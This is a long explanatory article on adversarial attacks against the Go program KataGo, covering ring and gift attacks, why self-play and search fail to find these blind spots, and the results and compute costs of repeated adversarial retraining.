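The mixed network did much better, so a network's design seems to affect how badly it misjudges rings. The improvement applies only to games from an old attack, though, and an adversary trained against the mixed network might win far more often. The convolutional network's result is more useful for finding the cause, because that network misjudged rings without having trained by self-play. Large rings are rare in both human games and KataGo's own games, so the part of Wu's explanation about scarce data looks stronger than the part about convolution.

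The transformer's vulnerability to the original adversary appeared early in training and showed no sign of going away as training continued. Both the transformer and the convolutional network trained for comparison lost to that adversary more often as they became stronger at ordinary Go.

### The gift attack

KataGo has made another rare mistake, unrelated to rings. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary against KataGo's December 2023 network, which had been training on ring positions for a year. They started the adversary from an early snapshot that did not yet use the cyclic attack, to encourage it to explore. The adversary was trained with about 6% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits.

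The trick takes only a few moves. KataGo needlessly adds a second stone to one that is already in danger, and the adversary captures both with a single stone. Normally, KataGo could capture that stone in return, but here that would leave the board exactly as it was before KataGo added its second stone, so the superko rule forbids it. Because KataGo can't recapture, a dead group of the adversary's comes back to life, which is a disaster for KataGo.

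KataGo had trained under superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that superko forbids. That input doesn't help much here because the recapture isn't yet illegal when KataGo gives its stones away, so the network has to predict the problem two moves ahead.

Wu found that the network's raw output in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule. He estimates that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions. The shape is fairly common in ordinary games, but the stones are usually played in an order that makes the gift harmless. His best guess is that the network learned that the shape is harmless and did not learn the exception. If so, the explanation is the same as for rings, since ignoring a rule that almost never matters adds almost nothing to the average loss.

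This explains why the network might rate the gift as safe, but not why KataGo makes it. Tseng and colleagues point out that KataGo would gain nothing from the gift even without superko.

The position looks familiar, unlike a large ring. Only its combination with a particular order of moves and a particular rule is rare, so a system that checked for unfamiliar positions might well miss it. The mistake is easier to correct by looking ahead, because the bad outcome is only two or three moves away. The adversary's win rate drops sharply when KataGo uses more than about 1,000 visits.

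### Two rules that fit the same data

In KataGo's case, the correct rule would have lowered the average loss slightly. In other cases, the training data give no reason to prefer the correct rule. Shah and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which each example joined two pictures. One class paired a handwritten 0 with a car, and the other paired a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either picture alone was enough to classify every example correctly. The networks they trained used only the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not change their predictions. Larger networks, adversarial training and combinations of several networks all gave the same result.

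This preference for simple features is called simplicity bias. The dataset also illustrates underspecification, which D'Amour and colleagues (2020) describe in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. Underspecification means that several rules do equally well on the available data but behave differently elsewhere. To find out whether a network recognises vehicles or ignores them, someone would have to test it on a 0 beside a truck, because both kinds of network do equally well on ordinary test examples.

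*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits this experiment and qualifies the conclusion. When its analysis focuses on the most important components of what a network has learned, the networks generally do respond to the vehicle. A network may therefore learn a useful feature even when a simpler one controls its output.

In a related effect called gradient starvation, a simple feature can hold back a better one. With the logarithmic loss used above, an example pushes the network's output in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. As *p* rises from 50% to 99%, the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01. Once a shortcut gives confident, correct answers on common examples, those examples do little to strengthen any other feature. In KataGo's case, if a liberty counter worked for ordinary groups, the network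 would have almost only the rings to learn a better method from.

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes the theorem behind this idea. The more strongly one feature predicts the answer, the less the trained network responds to another. According to the paper, the theorem concerns the end of training and does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking along the way. The paper's own explanation for image classifiers is that coarse patterns dominate learning early and limit how much the network learns about fine detail.

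Having many more examples of one group than another is enough to make a network learn a shortcut. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove for linear networks that the shortcut then corresponds to one of the network's dominant features, and that such features keep a large influence on its output after training. Linear networks are much simpler than KataGo's network, but experiments with a two-layer network and ResNet-18, a common image classifier, gave similar results.

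A network can also memorise rare cases instead of learning a general rule that covers them. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Feldman argued that this is sometimes necessary for the best average accuracy, because many datasets contain a long tail of rare types with one or a few examples each. Memorising helps most when a new case closely resembles a stored one. It is poorly suited to rings of stones in Go, because they differ in size, eyes, liberties and the groups around them.

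### When the simple rule is the right one

A preference for simple rules is also very useful. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) cites work linking this preference to networks' ability to handle new examples, including experiments in which a stronger preference improved performance on image tasks.

Learning features more evenly can help or hurt, depending on which feature is easier to learn. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares the standard training method, which favours the dominant feature, with Muon, a newer method that learns features more evenly. The networks were trained on images of digits with an extra pixel that gave a misleading clue. The standard method did better when the pixel was faint and the digit was the dominant feature, while Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

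The training examples can also determine whether a model learns a shortcut or the correct rule, and rarity is not always the reason it learns the shortcut. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to identify which points in a network are connected by a path. A two-layer model was almost perfect on random networks of 20 points, but it got almost none completely right when the networks were two separate chains of 10 points. Adding layers did not solve the problem.

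The model had partly learned to count links. Two points with many links each are usually connected in a random network, but not if they belong to separate clusters. The correct method is to trace paths, and the team proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can trace them over at most 3^*L* steps. Two layers are therefore enough for nine steps, the length of the chains, so the model could have learned this method.

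The trouble came from training examples with paths too long for the model to trace. The only way to lower its loss on them was to guess from the number of links, which strengthened the shortcut. When Ye and colleagues removed the examples with paths longer than nine steps, the same kind of model learned to trace paths and solved the chains. A small share of overlong examples did no harm. But when too many traceable paths were also removed, leaving only very short ones, the model failed on slightly longer paths.

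## Why do self-play and search not find the failure by themselves?

An image classifier trains only on the photographs it is given, which may include few ducks in fields. KataGo has two more ways to discover an error, because it generates its own training games and looks ahead before every move. Self-play could have produced the missing positions, and search could have shown that the network misjudges them, but neither happened for large rings of stones.

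### The loop between policy and data

KataGo's network learns by imitating its own search, which then uses the improved network. Wu calls this a feedback loop in the conversation that Go Magic adapted. The loop corrects an error in the network only when the search produces a different result.

Suppose a large black ring arises in self-play, and White could capture it, but the network rates it as safe. Both players use this network, so Black does not defend the ring and White does not attack it. The ring survives to the end of the game and Black wins. The network's value estimate is then trained on another game in which such a ring survived, so the mistake goes uncorrected.

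The error is even harder to notice because many natural rings are safe. Wu points out in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go* that a ring often has enough liberties or eyes to live anyway, so a network that miscounts them still gets the right answer.

Search is also unlikely to steer self-play games toward the trap. The adversary gave up most of the board to surround KataGo's ring of stones, and KataGo rates nearly every move in that plan as bad. The search therefore avoids those moves, and the network learns to suggest them even less often.

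According to KataGo's documentation, if the search keeps undervaluing a tactical move, the recent training games all come to support that low value. The probability the network gives the move can then fall almost to zero.

Self-play removes many weaknesses, and Wang and colleagues expect that it will already have found most exploits that are easy to discover. It can also find a hard one by chance. If White happens to capture a ring, the result contradicts KataGo's value estimate. KataGo also predicts who will own each point, so the correction falls mainly on the part of the board that it misjudged. But large rings are rare, and accidental captures of them are even rarer.

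### Which moves the search examines

A search could break the loop by trying White's attack anyway. Whether it does so depends on the formula that scores each move *c*. With the constant set to 1 for simplicity, the score is

$$V(c) + P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}$$

As before, *V* is the move's average value and *P* is its prior, the network's probability for it. *N* is the total number of visits to all the available moves, and *n*(*c*) is the number of visits to move *c*.

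An untried move has no *V* yet, so the program has to assume one. Suppose it assumes a value 0.1 below that of the current favourite. With *n* = 0, the untried move scores *V* − 0.1 + *P*√*N*, where *V* is now the favourite's value. The favourite has received nearly all the visits, so its own bonus is close to zero and it scores about *V*. The search therefore first tries the new move when *P*√*N* reaches 0.1, which happens at

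$$N \approx \left(\frac{0.1}{P}\right)^2$$

A move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit after about 10,000 visits to the position. Making the prior ten times smaller raises that number a hundredfold, so a move with a prior of 0.0001 gets its first visit after about 1,000,000.

Real blind spots have priors in this range. KataGo's documentation shows three positions in which an older network gave the correct move a probability of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. By the formula above, the search would first try those moves after about 8,300, 110,000 and 1.6 million visits. These numbers are about three times larger with the constants in Wu's 2019 paper, which multiply the bonus by 1.1 and can value untried moves at 0.2 below the average. The longest self-play searches in that paper stopped at 1,000 visits.

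*N* also counts only the visits that reach the position in question. If the neglected move is a reply ten moves from now, a search of a million visits may include only a few hundred that reach the position where it can be played.

The bonus grows without limit, so a search that ran forever would try every legal move. That guarantee has little practical value when the search needs millions of visits before it first tries a move.

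### When the right move looks no better than the others

Trying the right move helps a search only if the resulting position gets a better estimate than the alternatives. KataGo's estimate of its winning chances often collapses only one move before it loses the ring. If the search tries White's attack earlier, the estimate for Black is still above 99%, the same as after any other white move, so it gives the search no basis for exploring the attack further.

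Wu notes that when all the values are equal, the formula divides visits roughly in proportion to the priors. So if the network gives each move in a line of play a generous prior of 50%, a line of three moves gets about one visit in eight, but a line of twenty moves gets about one in a million.

More search helps against the gift attack because the damage appears within two or three moves. Once a visit reaches the damage, the value of that line changes and guides later visits. In a ring position, the value may not change until the line is almost complete.

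Other complicated fights have the same problem. KataGo Opening Books' *8x8 Highlights and Discoveries* warns that in one such fight on an 8×8 board, search can misjudge some lines even after millions of visits.

A longer search can even replace a right move with a wrong one. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) compared KataGo with an exact solver on endgame puzzles that White wins by half a point with perfect play. On the 22 original puzzles, a strong network chose a correct move 58% of the time without search and 74% of the time with 100 visits. As the limit increased towards 102,400 visits, the success rate rose at first and then fell.

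In one puzzle with four winning moves, KataGo began to choose one of them after 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing move as the search went on. Throughout the search, it gave the losing moves high chances of winning. The puzzles show that extra search is unreliable when the estimates cannot separate winning moves from losing ones. We can't infer from them how often this happens in real games, because they are composed puzzles with tiny margins and KataGo did much better on easier endgames.

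Search also suffers from the horizon effect, a problem since the early days of computer chess. A losing player makes pointless threats that the opponent has to answer, which push the loss beyond the point where the search stops. KataGo's documentation says that programs of its type do this too, and that their networks learn the delaying moves from self-play.

KataGo added a partial remedy in June 2023. Its network now produces a second set of move probabilities, trained mainly on positions where the player to move did better than expected, since delaying moves should be less common there. Using these probabilities in the search added 40 to 90 Elo points, which means winning about 56% to 63% of games against the version without them. The documentation lists fewer delaying moves as one possible reason for the gain. At the time, KataGo used the new probabilities only for playing and analysis,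 because nobody knew what would happen if self-play used them too.

### How KataGo looks for its own blind spots

KataGo's training includes several methods for finding moves that the network underrates. The oldest, taken from AlphaZero, is random noise. In self-play, KataGo replaces a quarter of the prior in the current position with noise. This is roughly like picking about 11 legal moves at random and giving each a prior of 2.5%. KataGo also drops the assumed penalty for untried moves in that position. An underrated move that receives noise gets its first visit almost at once.

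On an empty 19×19 board, any particular move has about a 3% chance of receiving this noise, which is enough to find a single good move over millions of games. If a plan needs five such moves, the chance that the right move receives noise on all five turns is about one in 40 million. Even then, the search would play each move only if it rated it highly enough.

Wu also found that a good move could look bad on its first visit and never get another. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to every move that has received at least one:

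$$n_{\text{forced}} = \sqrt{2\,P(c)\,N}$$

In a search of 1,000 visits, KataGo forces at least seven to a move that noise has raised to a 2.5% probability. Most of these moves are bad, so before training, KataGo removes the forced visits that the search would not have made otherwise. Seven visits can reveal a tactic that works within a few moves, but they are very unlikely to reveal one that takes a hundred moves to work.

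Later versions of KataGo direct half of the noise towards moves whose priors are low but still well above those of obviously bad moves. All three blind spots in the documentation involve moves of this kind. Even the move with a prior of 0.008% ranked above almost every arbitrary move on the board. The documentation calls the evidence for this method only suggestive, because nobody has tested it in controlled runs.

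Another technique gives extra training weight to surprising positions. KataGo spreads half of the training weight evenly over the positions it has searched fully, and divides the other half according to how far the search's choice of moves differed from the network's prediction. KataGo's documentation describes this as one of the larger improvements in its 2020 training run. But a position that the network and the search misjudge in the same way gets no extra weight, because the technique measures surprise by comparing the two.

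*Uncertainty-Guided Exploration for Efficient AlphaZero Training* proposes branching extra games from positions where the program is uncertain, because ordinary self-play explores them too little. This could help with rings only if the uncertainty measure identified positions that contain them, but KataGo's estimates in those positions are extremely confident.

Starting games from chosen positions avoids the problem of reaching them. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) describes Go-Exploit, which does this, and reports that it learned even more efficiently when combined with KataGo's forced visits. The difficulty is knowing which positions to choose. In the cases that KataGo's developers repaired this way, people already knew what was wrong.

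### Ladders and the flying dagger

A ladder is one of the first tactics that Go players learn. One player threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it to gain a liberty, and the first player threatens it again. The chain zigzags diagonally across the board until it reaches the edge and is captured, or until it meets a friendly stone and escapes. The right move may therefore depend on a stone in the far corner that the chain would reach only after dozens of moves, though a person can trace the diagonal by eye.

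*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a Go program trained by self-play, often mishandled ladders even though it was superhuman.

Wu handled ladders in KataGo with ordinary code that works them out and marks on the network's input which stones an opponent can capture this way and which moves would start a capture. These inputs were already in the 2019 version, so the network did not have to unlearn anything. Wu also tested a version without any of KataGo's Go-specific inputs and endgame shortcuts, and it took about 1.55 times as long to reach the same strength. This measures the combined effect of all these features, of which the ladder inputs are only one part.

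No short piece of code could do the same for the flying dagger, the corner opening that later defeated the self-play transformer, because it branches into an enormous number of variations. In *Flying dagger tesujis*, Wu, who posts as lightvector, writes that some of these lines are very difficult or outright blind spots for programs trained without help.

KataGo's main training run from January to June 2020 did not remove these blind spots. KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* describes later training in which 5% to 10% of the data, depending on the network, came from games that started from human or other external positions. Some of these positions came with a hint, a possibly good move that the search then had to examine more deeply. KataGo still played the games itself, so nobody told it who should win.

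According to the release notes, the new networks should handle the flying dagger significantly better, though still imperfectly. The notes don't give the training time, but they include a warning that the new networks may be slightly weaker against the earlier ones, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that self-play seldom produces. Ordinary self-play would have done little to favor skill in these rare shapes over general strength.

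KataGo's developers devoted a much larger share of self-play to a single famous problem, number 120 in the classical collection *Igo Hatsuyoron*. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that about 70% of the self-play games in that training run started from positions in the problem, and the rest were ordinary games. Many of the starting positions came from earlier human attempts to solve it. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* says that such programs have still not produced a definitive solution.

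A team member said in the LessWrong discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* that, after these repairs, neither ladders nor the flying dagger could consistently beat top programs. In both cases, people noticed a particular error and chose a remedy for it.

In *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that he had found serious errors on cyclic groups in other programs a couple of years before the attack, and that programs often misjudged two-headed dragons. As far as he knew, the adversary was the first program built by automated training that aimed for these positions. It also made examples much easier to generate.

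### Rock, paper, scissors

The discussion on LessWrong also included a more general explanation, that simple self-play can produce exploitable policies. Some researchers who study systems with several learning agents consider this textbook knowledge.

Suppose a program learning rock-paper-scissors always plays rock at first, and each round of training replaces the latest version with one that always beats it. The second version always plays paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. After three rounds the program is back where it started, though training seemed to make steady progress because each version won every game against its predecessor. For every version, there is still an opponent that would beat it every time.

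In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each option a third of the time breaks even on average against any opponent, but training only against the latest version never finds this policy. Training against the average of all past versions would approach it.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), by Balduzzi and colleagues, identifies a hidden assumption in self-play that a version which beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones. This holds in a transitive game, where if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

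Go differs from rock-paper-scissors because players take turns and can see the whole board. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player games of this kind, where one side's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy, so no opponent can exploit either of them. Self-play's cycling in rock-paper-scissors therefore doesn't explain KataGo's weakness by itself.

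The proof assumes that each round of self-play finds a best response to the current policy. *DiffFP* (2025) explains that self-play can converge in principle under this condition, but KataGo's training didn't meet it. The best response to KataGo would include building rings, and training did not find that response. *DiffFP* adds that progress can stall even in transitive games, either because small changes no longer help or because the network cannot represent a good enough policy.

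The evidence from KataGo fits a stall better than a cycle. In a cycle, the program would learn to handle rings, forget, and become vulnerable again. Nobody has shown this happening in KataGo's ordinary training. A network trained only on human games also misjudged rings, and it had no self-play that could have caused a cycle. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, improved smoothly, with no sign of oscillation or sudden forgetting. However, a smooth rise in playing strength could hide a cycle in something as rare as rings.

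Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's weaknesses changed during training. An attack that worked against an early version did not work well against later ones, and the final attack worked against a version from about a quarter of the way through training but not against the earliest one they tested. These results show old weaknesses disappearing and new ones appearing, but they don't show an old weakness coming back, which a cycle would also require.

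KataGo loses to an adversary that amateurs can beat, which weakens one reason for optimism. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger, which would make cycles less of a concern for a program like KataGo. Strong players who try to play well may still rank in a nearly consistent order, but KataGo's place in that order did not protect it from an opponent outside it.

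One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that cycling and a poorly suited network could together make the failure persist. Suppose a network cannot learn a general rule for rings, and an opponent keeps building them in the top left corner. The network might learn to avoid rings there, so the opponent moves to the top right. The network then learns to avoid rings in the top right but forgets what it learned about the top left, and the cycle continues indefinitely. This requires an opponent that keeps looking for rings, which ordinary self-play did not provide.

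## What happened when the weakness was trained against?

In December 2022, David Wu began training KataGo on positions that self-play had failed to produce. A small share of its training games now started with a large ring already on the board, and KataGo played both sides from there. The network soon learned to beat the original cyclic attack. Researchers then retrained the attack against three later KataGo networks, and it won a large share of its games against each.

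### KataGo's extra training, 2022 to 2024

At first, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from these positions, which Wu wrote by hand to resemble the original attack. Go players online kept finding other kinds of ring that KataGo misjudged, and Wu added those too. Tseng and colleagues report that the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Wu estimates that dangerous large rings occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so even the first batch of added games made these rings at least 80% more common. The added games were probably also more instructive than natural ones, because they started while the attack was under way.

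After about two months, Wu reported that the network's predictions for these positions had changed a lot and were still improving. By May 2023, KataGo could beat the original adversary without using search, winning 1,882 of 2,000 games, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research team's website. The 2022 network had lost every test game under the same conditions.

The team then trained the adversary further against the May 2023 network, and later against networks from December 2023 and May 2024. In each row of this table, the adversary had trained to beat the network it was playing, or an almost identical one.

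| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the extra training | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

All of these searches are long. The team estimates that, with 64 visits per move, the last two networks are already stronger than the best humans. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%.

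Part of the rise in win rates from 2023 to 2024 comes from a better attack, so the rise doesn't mean that KataGo was getting worse at handling rings. The adversary trained against the May 2024 network won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, while the adversary made for the December 2023 network won only 27%.

The better attack also took less training to find. Both adversaries started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. The December adversary needed another 1,098 GPU-days of training, and the May 2024 adversary needed 293. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the newer network was easier to exploit. They think the December adversary needed more training because they repeatedly switched it to newer KataGo networks over several months, and because it happened to settle on a narrow form of the attack that was hard to improve. Including earlier training,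 each of the three retrained adversaries took between 9% and 13% as much computation to train as the network it attacked.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

KataGo's results against fixed and adaptive attacks are very different. A fixed attack doesn't change after the defence is built, while an adaptive attack is trained further against that defence.

In February 2024, Wu added positions to the training data from the two adversaries that had beaten the December 2023 network, one using rings and the other the gift attack. By May, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games at 512 visits. But an adversary trained against the May network won 75% of its games at 4,096 visits. Someone who tested the May network only against the two earlier adversaries might have thought the problem was nearly solved.

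KataGo also learned to resist the second ring attack faster than the first. The original adversary's win rate dropped sharply only after several hundred million training steps, each using one position. KataGo was adding about 200 million steps a month at the time, so this took at least a couple of months. The second repair may have been faster because the network had already learned something general about rings, but Wu had also had a year to improve his collection of positions, and nobody has separated the two effects.

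All three retrained adversaries still used rings, but in different forms. The adversary that beat the May 2023 network moved its ring from the corner to the middle of one side. The next one built nearly the same arrangement of stones inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the extra training left this adversary fewer shapes that still worked. The May 2024 adversary made the ring larger and longer.

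A human defends against all of these the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring before the ring runs out of liberties. The inner group has few liberties and cannot escape. The team judges that an amateur who took over from KataGo at the right moment could do this almost every time.

The extra training did make KataGo harder for people to beat. Kellin Pelrine, who had won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program in 2023, needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network with that network's own version of the attack, although KataGo used only 512 visits. The ring alone was no longer enough, because KataGo kept responding to the danger in time. *Positional adversarial training*, another page of the team's website, describes how he finally won. His key move filled one of the ring's liberties, but it also threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the ring,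 so it would have been a natural move even for a player with no interest in the ring. KataGo played elsewhere twice and lost all of those stones.

Pelrine then tried the larger ring from 2024 against the same network. This time KataGo used 4,096 visits, and he won on his third attempt. So KataGo's new resistance depended heavily on the form of the ring, for a human attacker as well as for a program.

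### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's training may have been too limited to be a fair test, because rings made up a tiny share of the games and people had to write or collect the positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore ran a more aggressive version, iterated adversarial training, which alternates between attack and defence.

The researchers started with the June 2022 KataGo network and the original adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo.

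During the defence, KataGo played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the adversary and the rest against itself. KataGo trained only on its own moves, so the games against the adversary supplied about 10% of the new data. The team chose this share after trial runs. KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when 20% or more of the data came from these games, and it learned the defence more slowly when 5% or less did.

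In each round of defence, KataGo using 256 visits per move soon won more than 95% of its games against the latest adversary. It rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary plays very badly by normal standards. In the first round, the team trained it for 61 processor-days in the hope of a perfect score, but its win rate levelled off below 100% after 14. With only 4 visits per move, KataGo remained vulnerable throughout.

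Each KataGo network could still beat all the earlier adversaries. If cycling were the problem, the networks would have forgotten old defences as they learned new ones. But games from earlier rounds stayed in the training data, so the networks kept training on the old attacks. The experiment doesn't show which defences they would have kept without those games.

The adversaries kept finding new rings instead. In the first round, the adversary put a small living group inside the ring. In the second, it used a very large one. In rounds four to six, it built the inner group at the edge of its own territory and let KataGo come in and cut the group off, which closed the ring. In rounds seven and eight, the inner group contained shapes where the players could capture and recapture a single stone. The ninth adversary settled on a small diamond shape.

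The ninth adversary won 59% of its games against the ninth network at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also won 36% at 4,096 visits against KataGo's own December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. KataGo's network had learned about rings from positions that people collected, and the ninth network had learned about them from games against adversaries, but both still lost to some of the same rings.

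### An attacker from outside

All nine adversaries descended from one another, so the team also trained a separate one. It started from an early snapshot of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, and it trained only against the finished ninth network. It could have learned to exploit any kind of weakness, but it also ended up using rings.

Its rings contain many "bamboo joints", in which two pairs of stones face each other across a one-point gap. A bamboo joint is normally a very safe connection, because if the opponent plays at one of the two points in the gap, the owner connects at the other. The adversary surrounds the ring and then threatens to split one of the joints. KataGo connects as usual, which fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring on the next move. KataGo could have saved it by capturing any of several loose stones the adversary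 had left around the board.

This adversary won 81% of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, after training with only 5% of the computation behind the ninth network. At 4,096 visits, it won just 4%. Another adversary, which started from the finished original attack, had almost the same trouble. It won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. (It also passed on its first few turns, giving KataGo free moves.)

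These low figures suggest that the nine rounds gave KataGo some protection when it searches for long enough. In 2022, the original adversary had quickly progressed from beating short searches to beating long ones, but these two adversaries stopped improving before they got that far. The ninth adversary still won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so there were winning attacks against long searches that the outside attackers had failed to find.

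The adversaries in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the networks they trained on, yet the ninth adversary beat all of those networks, even at 4,096 visits. The earlier adversaries might have found winning strategies with more training. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against long searches. A long period without progress in an adversary's training is therefore weak evidence that its opponent is safe. Luck and the choice of starting point also seem to matter. The earlier adversaries had probably got stuck refining the first partly successful strategy they found.

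The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The ninth network lost 66% of its games to the June 2022 network it started from, with both using 4,096 visits. It was still far stronger than any human, and the team had accepted in advance that it would lose some strength. Wu has less reason to accept this, since most people use KataGo to study normal games.

### Was attacking cheap or expensive?

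The ninth adversary took only 26% as much computation to train as the network it beat, which suggests that attacking takes relatively little computation. But over all nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo against them, which suggests the opposite. The computation used in each round, measured in days on a single graphics processor, helps to explain why the team's two figures seem to conflict.

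| Round | Training KataGo | Training the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 |

The factor of 18 compares the two totals, 5,114 and 282. It leaves out everything that happened before the first round.

The ninth adversary took 7,337 days of compute in total, which is 26% of the ninth network's 28,296. The adversary's total is the 5,114 days in the table plus 2,223 for the original adversary. Of the network's total, 21,681 days went into KataGo's ordinary training up to June 2022 and 282 into the nine defences. Most of the remaining 6,330 or so went into making the original adversary and the first eight retrained ones, which KataGo needed to train against. Both totals therefore include the compute used to make those adversaries.

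Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The 26% is the computation an attacker needs to beat a finished program, as a share of the computation used to build it. The factor of 18 compares the two parts of the defender's work. Finding all nine attacks took about 24% as much computation as KataGo's ordinary training, while training against them took only 1.3%.

The factor of 18 depends partly on how the experiment was run. The team used judgement to decide when to stop training each adversary, and games against a KataGo that searches heavily take a lot of compute. The team also thinks a bad choice of practice opponents wasted about 420 days in round four, though the factor is still nearly 17 without those days.

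Tseng and colleagues see some hope in how little compute KataGo needs to learn to resist any particular attack. Training it against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect it from all of them. That would require a much faster way of finding attacks, or a network that learns more from each one. After nine rounds, the collection was still far too small.

### Months of retraining for a small board

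Wu retrained KataGo for the 9×9 board, making much heavier use of the positions it was getting wrong. He wanted to build a book of good openings, but the main network repeatedly changed its evaluations of lines and refuted its own play. He released the retrained network in October 2023.

KataGo's release notes, *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, describe several months of training on data from three powerful graphics processors. The games started from a wide range of positions, some taken from an earlier failed attempt at the opening book and others from games by humans and strong programs. Wu also included blind spots that people had found by hand, and games in which one version of KataGo had far more computing time than the other.

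In some fast tests from varied openings, the new network was up to 200 Elo points stronger on 9×9 than the main one, equivalent to scoring about 76% against it. But according to KataGo's notes, it probably judges a small proportion of 9×9 positions worse than before, because a retrained network has its own random blind spots.

The effect on the full board was worse. The network still runs on 19×19, but its estimates there have drifted from what is fair, and it seems to have forgotten some important corner sequences. According to the notes, this happened because months of training reused its capacity for 9×9. During that training it played a tiny number of games on boards from 7×7 to 11×11, to keep a basic sense of how board sizes differ, and none on 19×19.

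Wu's opening book has continued to improve. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) announces a version about 70% larger than the last. Most of the openings that the old book considered draws are still draws, and the announcement reports no known complete reversals among the major openings. Deeper in the book, many positions have changed from winning to losing. Because the book is made by long searches, its changes reflect more than the network's own errors. Still, this pattern is consistent with the results with rings. Concentrated training and search have made the common lines reliable, and the remaining mistakes are in lines that few people will play.

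### KataGo since 2024

In a conversation that Go Magic adapted into an article, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all such positions. The article has no date, but the interviewer describes the original research as a year or two old.

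Wu's explanation is that there are too many combinations. When two groups race to capture each other, the result depends on how many liberties each has, how many they share, whether either has an eye, and how big the eye is. There may also be a fight over a single stone, and sometimes three or four groups are involved. Adding a ring multiplies these cases. Six such features with five possible values each would give 15,625 combinations, before counting the different sizes and positions of the ring. Extra examples can make the network right about most of them, but an adversary needs only one that the network still gets wrong and that can be reached reliably.

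KataGo's developers kept adding training examples of blind spots and particular misjudgments through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, the project's page of special-purpose networks. The page also warns that a very small network from that year may be even weaker in fights between very large groups than Go networks already are.

The latest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested against adversaries was from May 2024. KataGo had just begun to release a larger and stronger type of network, but the team left it out because they would have had to adapt their attack software to run it. KataGo's May 2026 release notes, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, list experimental support for training transformers, though the playing program could not yet use them.

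The win rates from 2024 may not apply to these newer networks, which have had more training on rings and have different designs. But their greater strength is no reason to assume that they are safe, as the results with the vision transformer showed. Testing whether they are safe would require training a new adversary against them, because running an old one would measure only how well they resist a fixed attack.

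### Which kind of slow?

Seventeen months after Wu began training KataGo against the weakness, a new ring attack still beat it in most games. The nine-round experiment is better evidence that neural networks are hard to correct, because it used far more examples of the attack and the weakness still remained.

Training KataGo to defend against a known attack took little computation. It reached its best win rate against the original adversary after 14 processor-days, less than a thousandth of what its ordinary training had taken. Covering the whole class of ring attacks is harder. The team spent more than 5,000 processor-days looking for attacks and was still finding them when its computing budget ran out.

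The best evidence is about the number of examples. To learn to resist one attack, KataGo trained on about 16 million positions in those 14 days, of which at most a tenth, or 1.6 million, came from games against the adversary. A rough calculation for KataGo's main training gives a similar number. That training used about 970 million positions between December 2022 and May 2023. If games that began with rings supplied 0.08% to 0.3% of them, the network saw roughly one to three million positions from those games before it could beat the original adversary without search.

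KataGo may have used more than it needed, but those amounts are still enormous compared with the few examples that, in Wu's experience, a person needs.

A different training method might need fewer examples. In the nine-round experiment, the team made each adjustment to the network a tenth of the size used in KataGo's normal training. They had tried the normal size first, but it made KataGo much weaker at ordinary Go early in training.

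## Why does a heavily trained policy change slowly?

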